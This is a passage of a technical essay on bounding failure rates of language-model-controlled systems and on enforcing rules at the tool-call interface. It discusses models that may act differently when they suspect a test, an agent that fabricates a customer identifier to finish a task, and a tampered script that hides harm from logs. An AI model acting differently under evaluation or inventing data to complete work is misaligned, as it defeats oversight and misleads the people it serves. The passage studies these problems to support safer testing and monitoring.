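The guarantee also assumes, as Lamb and colleagues specify, that the model writing the responses keeps the same weights, decoding settings and system prompt, and that the distribution of prompts stays the same. If any of these changes, the guarantee has to be recomputed. An operator who changes only the vehicle's language model therefore also loses the guarantee on the judge.

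### One percent of instructions that the generator never produces

Suppose the warehouse engineer writes a program that generates instructions by combining errands, loads and ways of speaking, with weights taken from a month of recorded instructions. Each run draws a new instruction, new movements for the person, new sensor errors and one response from the language model. In 3,000 runs, the vehicle never exceeds 0.5 metres per second within 2 metres of a person. With 95 percent confidence, the vehicle breaks this limit in fewer than about one run in a thousand.

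The engineer then learns that 1 percent of real instructions are of a kind the generator never produces, such as orders given half in Polish. The 3,000 runs contain no information about them. Let *r* be the failure rate on these instructions, which could be anything up to 1:

```
failure rate in use = 0.99 · p + 0.01 · r
                    ≤ 0.99 · 0.001 + 0.01 · 1
                    = 0.011
```

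The bound is now eleven times looser. For a vehicle that receives 200 instructions a shift, the upper limit on expected violations rises from one every five shifts to about two per shift. The true rate may be far lower, but there is not enough evidence from the runs to establish that.

Even three million runs of the same kind without a violation would leave the bound just over 1 percent. But if about 300 runs with half-Polish instructions produced no violation, *r* would be at most 1 percent, and the overall bound would fall to 0.11 percent. The confidence would be at least 90 percent instead of 95, because both bounds have to hold at once.

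This calculation takes the 1 percent as known. The engineer would have to estimate it by reading recorded instructions and checking whether the generator could have written each one. To claim a total failure rate of at most one in a thousand, the engineer could allow half of that for failures on generated instructions and half for instructions outside the generator's range. At 95 percent confidence overall, the engineer would need about 7,400 runs without a violation and about 7,400 recorded instructions, all within that range.

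If the generator is a grammar, a parser can check whether a sentence is within its range, but a strict grammar would probably miss far more than 1 percent of what workers say. A language model can in principle write almost any sentence, so the tester has to ask how often it writes each kind.

Those frequencies matter even for sentences the generator does write. If some kinds of instruction are up to ten times as common in use as in the test, the bound on the covered part must be ten times as large. Adding the missing 1 percent gives a total bound of just under 2 percent.

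### Whether the bound still holds in use

Many instructions are replies to something the vehicle has just done, so the tester needs a simulated user who reacts, not just a generator of single sentences. The adaptive questioner in Lumos is a very simple one, with a fixed rule for what to ask after a refusal. A language model could play a warehouse worker more naturally. Either way, the bound describes how often the vehicle fails with that simulated user. If the simulated worker always rephrases a misunderstood order politely, the test won't show what happens when a real worker repeats the order louder and adds "no, the other one". Before relying on the result, the engineer should compare simulated conversations with recorded ones, especially the turns that follow a misunderstanding, where the two are most likely to differ.

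Testers who use recorded instructions don't have to imitate users, but the recordings go out of date. Jones and colleagues note that data from a trial with real users can reduce the mismatch between test and deployment but do not account for changes over time. New staff or a new product line, for example, can shift the distribution of instructions. Any bound on the failure rate should therefore be reported with the date the instructions were recorded. If the operator draws a fresh random sample of instructions each month and runs them in simulation, the bound at least describes recent use.

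Changes to the model are easier to handle, provided the operator knows about them. Even changing the temperature setting can matter. When Nazeri and colleagues sampled responses to one prompt from the same model, they found no harmful responses at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. After an update, the warehouse engineer can run the 3,000 test instructions through the new language model and compare its destinations and target speeds with the old model's. If both are identical for an instruction, its old simulated run still applies, because the network π and the person's movements haven't changed. The other instructions need new runs. This shortcut is valid only if nobody used the 3,000 instructions to train or select the new model.

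A model may also respond differently when it classifies an instruction as a test. A language model's response, or the reasoning before it, sometimes includes a statement that the model may be under evaluation. Such a statement doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result. But an interval computed from test runs bounds the failure rate under test, and it applies in the aisle only if the model would respond the same way there.

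## Limiting what language can cause

An engineer who cannot test every sentence can build the vehicle so that the speed limit does not depend on any sentence. The language model still listens to the worker, but ordinary software discards whatever it outputs unless it is one of these commands:

```
deliver(load, bay, speed)   20 loads, 12 bays, speeds 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0
wait
stop
ask                         the vehicle asks the worker to repeat
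```

That makes 963 possible commands, however many sentences lead to them. The network π then drives toward the chosen speed. Between π and the motor, the engineer adds a speed limiter, a few lines of code that can overrule the network's acceleration *a*:

```
measured distance below 4.5:   a = the smaller of π's a and (0.5 − v) / δ
otherwise:                     a = π's a
```

As before, δ is the time step of 0.1 seconds and the motor brakes at no more than 2 metres per second squared. Within 4.5 metres of a person, the limiter slows the vehicle to 0.5 metres per second and holds it at that speed.

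### Checking the limiter instead of the sentences

In the worst case, which can be worked out by hand, the vehicle and the person approach each other at full speed, and the sensor reads 4.5 metres when the true distance is 4.4. The limiter therefore starts one step late, at 4.05 metres. Seven steps of braking bring the speed down to 0.6 metres per second, with the person 2.02 metres away. One step later the person is within 2 metres, but the vehicle has slowed to 0.5 metres per second. The requirement holds by 2 centimetres, whatever acceleration π outputs and whatever the worker says.

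With the limiter, the vehicle takes about 17 seconds to pass someone standing at the side of the aisle, instead of less than five, because it crawls for most of the 9 metres. The calculation also still depends on its earlier conditions, so it does not cover a worker who steps out from behind a rack 2.5 metres ahead.

The general argument has three premises:

1. **Interface.** The language model can affect the world only through a fixed set of commands.
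2. **Requirement.** The formula refers only to those commands and to quantities that software can read directly.
3. **Enforcement.** A checked program stops or alters every action that would break the formula.

If all three are true, no sentence can make the system break the formula. This also removes most of the difficulties that open-ended language creates for the tester. The commands form a declared set and the rest of the input consists of numbers, so a search can again move in small steps. Checking the speed limit no longer requires knowing how often workers say particular things, because the calculation covers every command. The limiter receives no words, so it cannot react to wording that suggests a test, and the operator can replace the language model without repeating the calculation.

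The argument does not show that the model chose the command the worker meant. If the model turns "bay four" into bay fourteen, the vehicle will obey the speed limit but go to the wrong bay. The engineer can measure this error separately, without a simulator, by having people write down the intended command for a random sample of recorded instructions and comparing their answers with the model's. If 299 instructions produce no mismatch, the zero-failure bound gives 95 percent confidence that the model gets fewer than 1 percent wrong, as long as workers keep speaking as they did in the recordings. This guarantee is far weaker than the one for the speed limit, but going to the wrong bay usually does less harm than a collision.

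### Enforcing rules on an agent's tool calls

A software agent's interface consists of tool calls, which are structured requests such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) states the premise that an agent's reasoning affects the outside world only through the tool calls it issues.

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, enforce temporal rules at this point. Their system, Agent-C, uses rules like this one for an online shop, shown here in simplified form:

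```
before    get_order_details(order)
require   an earlier find_user_id_by_email(...) that found a user,
          and the order belongs to that user
```

Agent-C reads the owner of the order from the shop's database, not from the conversation. When the language model begins a tool call, the system proceeds as follows:

1. It lets the model write the name of the tool and the arguments, and checks that each argument has the right type.
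2. It looks up the database facts that the rules mention.
3. It asks a solver whether the calls so far, plus the new one, can still be continued in a way that satisfies every rule.
4. If they can, the call runs. If not, the system deletes the call and the model writes another.

Many commercial providers do not reveal the probabilities this needs, so for their models Agent-C requests a whole new response. If the model produces no acceptable call within a fixed number of attempts, it gets an error message and no tool runs. Kamath and colleagues prove that a call that passes the check never makes the rules impossible to satisfy.

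Agent-C was tested on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks (115 for a shop and 50 for an airline) in which a second language model plays the customer. With Agent-C, every agent tested followed the rules in every conversation. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 93 percent of the shop's conversations and 70 percent of the airline's. In 17 further shop tasks, the simulated customer wanted something forbidden, such as details of another person's order. Agent-C reduced the share of these in which Sonnet 4.5 completed the harmful task from 29 percent to zero.

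The 100 percent conformance rate is expected from the proof, because Agent-C enforces the same policy that defines a conforming conversation. The result confirms that the software works, but it is not evidence that the rules were right.

Tools can also reintroduce a dependence on how language is interpreted. Some changes require the customer's explicit consent, so Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool that only records approval. This leaves the labelling problem to the agent, which could take "hmm, maybe" for a yes, call the tool, and then make the change without breaking any rule.

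Kamath and colleagues also had Sonnet 4.5 write the shop's rules from the policy document. A small agent, Qwen3-8B, got identical scores with these rules and the handwritten ones. This is encouraging given the poor results of translating into other formal languages, although a policy about a few named tools is an easy case.

### Intervening before a violation

Blocking works only for rules that a particular action can break. If a rule requires an agent to eventually answer a complaint, the agent can break it by doing nothing, which leaves no call to block. ContrAgent, a system by Xiao and colleagues, treats such a duty as pending until the session ends and only then reports a failure if it is unmet.

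Alamdari and colleagues try to act earlier. They extended TRAC, their method of labelling each step and tracking the rule with ordinary software, so that it also looks ahead. At each step it samples several ways the agent might continue and counts how many of them break a rule within the next three steps. If the share is above a threshold, the monitor intervenes in one of these ways:

- **Resample:** generate five candidate outputs and keep the one with the fewest predicted violations.
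- **Inject:** add the unfinished part of the rule to the prompt in plain words and ask the agent to double-check.
- **Switch:** take the next output from a copy of the model whose prompt contains only the rules, not the task.

Alamdari and colleagues ran each method 40 times in each of three text environments. For every combination of agent and environment, at least one intervention lowered the violation rate with no significant loss in task performance. The best intervention varied, so a tester has to compare them for each system. The interventions make violations rarer but do not rule them out. The researchers also avoided agents so capable that they seldom broke a rule, so the benefit for the strongest current models is unknown.

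Dantas and colleagues describe a similar monitor, ProbGuard, which learns a statistical model of the agent from past runs. With household agents, it cut unsafe behaviour by 65 percent while the agents still completed 80 percent of their tasks. Nobody has compared it with outright blocking on the same tasks.

### Giving a robot a formula

A robot model can also receive the requirement as input. Wang and colleagues built Logic-VLA, which takes a spoken task and a signal temporal logic formula, and encodes the formula as a graph of its operators and thresholds. It trains first on flights that satisfied their formulas, then on pairs of similar flights in which one satisfied the formula and the other violated it. On a simulated drone, Logic-VLA raised the share of flights that satisfied the formula by 25 to 41 percentage points over the original model, and lowered success on the spoken task by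 at most 1.8 points.

Those figures apply only when the sentence and the formula do not conflict. If a worker says "right up close to the table" and the formula requires 2 metres of clearance, the training does not determine which one the drone will follow.

In *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) give their robot model, TL-VLA, its tasks as formulas instead of sentences. On the CALVIN benchmark, it completed five tasks in a row in 62.3 percent of attempts, compared with about 49 percent for a similar model given sentences. The gain depended on special pretraining, without which the model given formulas managed only 30.8 percent. Formulas helped more when the tasks were logically complicated. On planning formulas not seen in training, TL-VLA scored 59.6 percent, compared with 48.4 percent for the model given formulas but no special pretraining and 37.0 percent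 for the model given sentences.

Neither system satisfies the enforcement premise, because a trained network can fail to follow a formula just as it can fail to follow a sentence. Formulas have a more modest advantage in testing. Their grammar lets a tester generate them systematically, and the tester can score the run with the same formula the robot was given. But the warehouse worker still gives instructions in sentences, which could be mistranslated into formulas.

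### What blocking costs

An August 2026 survey by Dantas and colleagues describes a study of agents that handle transactions. A checker stopped 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly. The study calls this the "verifier tax".

The 94 percent figure comes from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a study of 2,970 conversations on the same shop and airline tasks that Kamath and colleagues used. The checker is a language model with the policy in its prompt. It approves or rejects each proposed tool call, but after three rejections in a row the last proposal goes through anyway. In the shop tasks, it stopped 94 percent of the rule-breaking proposals from one agent, GPT-OSS-20B.

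The detailed results do not support the inference from the two numbers that blocking ruins tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents completed within the rules, first without a checker and then with one. For comparison, Kamath and colleagues tested DynaGuard, another language model that judges an agent's actions against a written policy.

| Checker | Agent | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
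| Sah and colleagues' language model | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 → 0.6 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Sah and colleagues' language model | GLM-4-9B | 2.6 → 2.9 | 0.7 → 4.7 |
| DynaGuard | Qwen3-8B | 11.3 → 7.2 | 12.0 → 16.8 |
| Agent-C | Qwen3-8B | 11.3 → 42.1 | 12.0 → 39.3 |
| Agent-C | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5 → 80.5 | 42.0 → 43.5 |

In Sah and colleagues' experiment, almost no task was completed safely even without a checker, so blocking actions could hardly reduce the number of safe completions. Adding the checker changed the share of tasks completed, safely or not, by at most 3.4 percentage points. Sah and colleagues stress that agents seldom recovered after a rejection, but the success rate was 18.7 percent in conversations where the checker rejected something and no tool returned an error, and only 21.3 percent in conversations with neither problem. The clearest drawback was extra computation, since agents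 with a checker used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, partly for an added planning step. Agent-C also slows an agent down, by 44 percent in tests with Qwen3-32B.

In their survey, Dantas and colleagues list the claim as "Enforcement reduces SSR", where SSR is the share of tasks completed safely and correctly, but the original figures show no reduction. They warn that the finding rests on a single study and give it the lowest of four certainty ratings, the same rating they give the claim that enforcement achieves 100 percent conformance. Two other benchmarks partly support a gap between taking safe actions and completing tasks safely. On one, the best agent completed fewer than 40 percent of tasks while keeping to every safety constraint, but no checker was blocking its actions.

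The tasks cannot be the main reason Agent-C did so much better, because both studies used the same ones. The agents differed, and GLM-4-9B completed only about 5 percent of the shop's tasks at all, which limits how many it could complete safely. Sah and colleagues also cut conversations off after 15 or 30 turns and had a much smaller model play the customer.

The audit's rules differed even more from the checker's. By far the most common violation in the shop was an invented identifier. In one conversation without a checker, a customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The shop's system accepted this, and the agent completed the task. Sah and colleagues count such conversations as unsafe in their audit. But they instructed their checker to approve every tool that searches for a customer's identity, so it would have approved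 this lookup if it followed its instructions.

The measures differ for the same reason. Agent-C's rule requires the order to belong to the user the agent found, which blocks most guesses, but it doesn't require the customer to have supplied the email address. Some conversations that Kamath and colleagues count as conforming might therefore fail the stricter audit, and nobody has yet rescored them.

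The two middle rows of the checkers' results, for DynaGuard and Agent-C with Qwen3-8B, give the fairest comparison because the agent, tasks and measure were the same. Agent-C did far better in both settings, so the kind of checker matters. Exact rules do not always give the best result, though. With Qwen3-32B on the airline tasks, the agent completed 38.7 percent within the rules under AgentSpec, a simpler rule-based system, compared with 35.8 percent under Agent-C, although with AgentSpec it also broke a rule in about a fifth of all conversations.

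### Harm that gets past the interface

A permitted call can do more than its name suggests. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an agent editing a document runs a script called audit.py. Someone has tampered with the script, and it secretly creates an unauthorised directory, which a later cleanup step removes. The log shows only an ordinary call, and the final state of the computer looks clean. The interface premise is false here because the agent affected the machine in a way the call did not describe.

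Fu and colleagues' tool, RAS-Eval, handles this by recording facts about the computer during the run, such as whether that directory exists, then checking a temporal formula against them. It records only the facts its formulas mention, which keeps the overhead low but means someone must have thought to include the directory in a formula. Because the check happens after the run, it can detect the harm but not prevent it.

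Harm can also come from a series of calls that are each allowed. If a shop limits each refund to 100 dollars, an agent could still pay out 900 dollars in nine refunds. This is easier to fix, because every amount passes through the interface. ContrAgent tracks running counts and totals, so an engineer can limit the sum as well as each payment.

Limiting tool calls doesn't prevent harm caused by what the system says. Alamdari and colleagues mention a 2024 case in which Air Canada was held responsible for false statements by its chatbot. If the warehouse vehicle tells a worker that the next aisle is clear when a forklift is coming, the vehicle's own speed limiter won't protect the worker from the forklift. ContrAgent can check an agent's output, but only by matching patterns. It could catch anything that looks like a card number, but not a plausible false promise.

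An engineer could restrict the vehicle's speech as well as its commands, limiting it to approved sentences such as "Taking load seven to bay four". Software would fill in the details, and a program could check them against the vehicle's records. This is reasonable for a vehicle that carries pallets, but it would remove most of the reason for using a language model in a chatbot meant to answer unexpected questions.

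The hardest case is a rule that nobody thought to write. Suppose a vehicle pushes against a ladder at 0.4 metres per second while a worker is standing on it. The vehicle has kept to its speed limit, carried out a permitted command and satisfied every formula. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that determining everything a monitor should label can be difficult, and that a formal rule may miss part of the social concept it is meant to express.

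Allowing only listed commands helps somewhat, because the vehicle can't do something that has no command, but the engineer still has to foresee the consequences of the listed commands. To find missing rules, people can watch a random sample of simulated runs that passed every formula and write a new rule for each harm they notice. If they see none, the zero-failure bound limits how common the harms they would recognise can be. But they will never see the harm involving the ladder if the simulator has no ladders.
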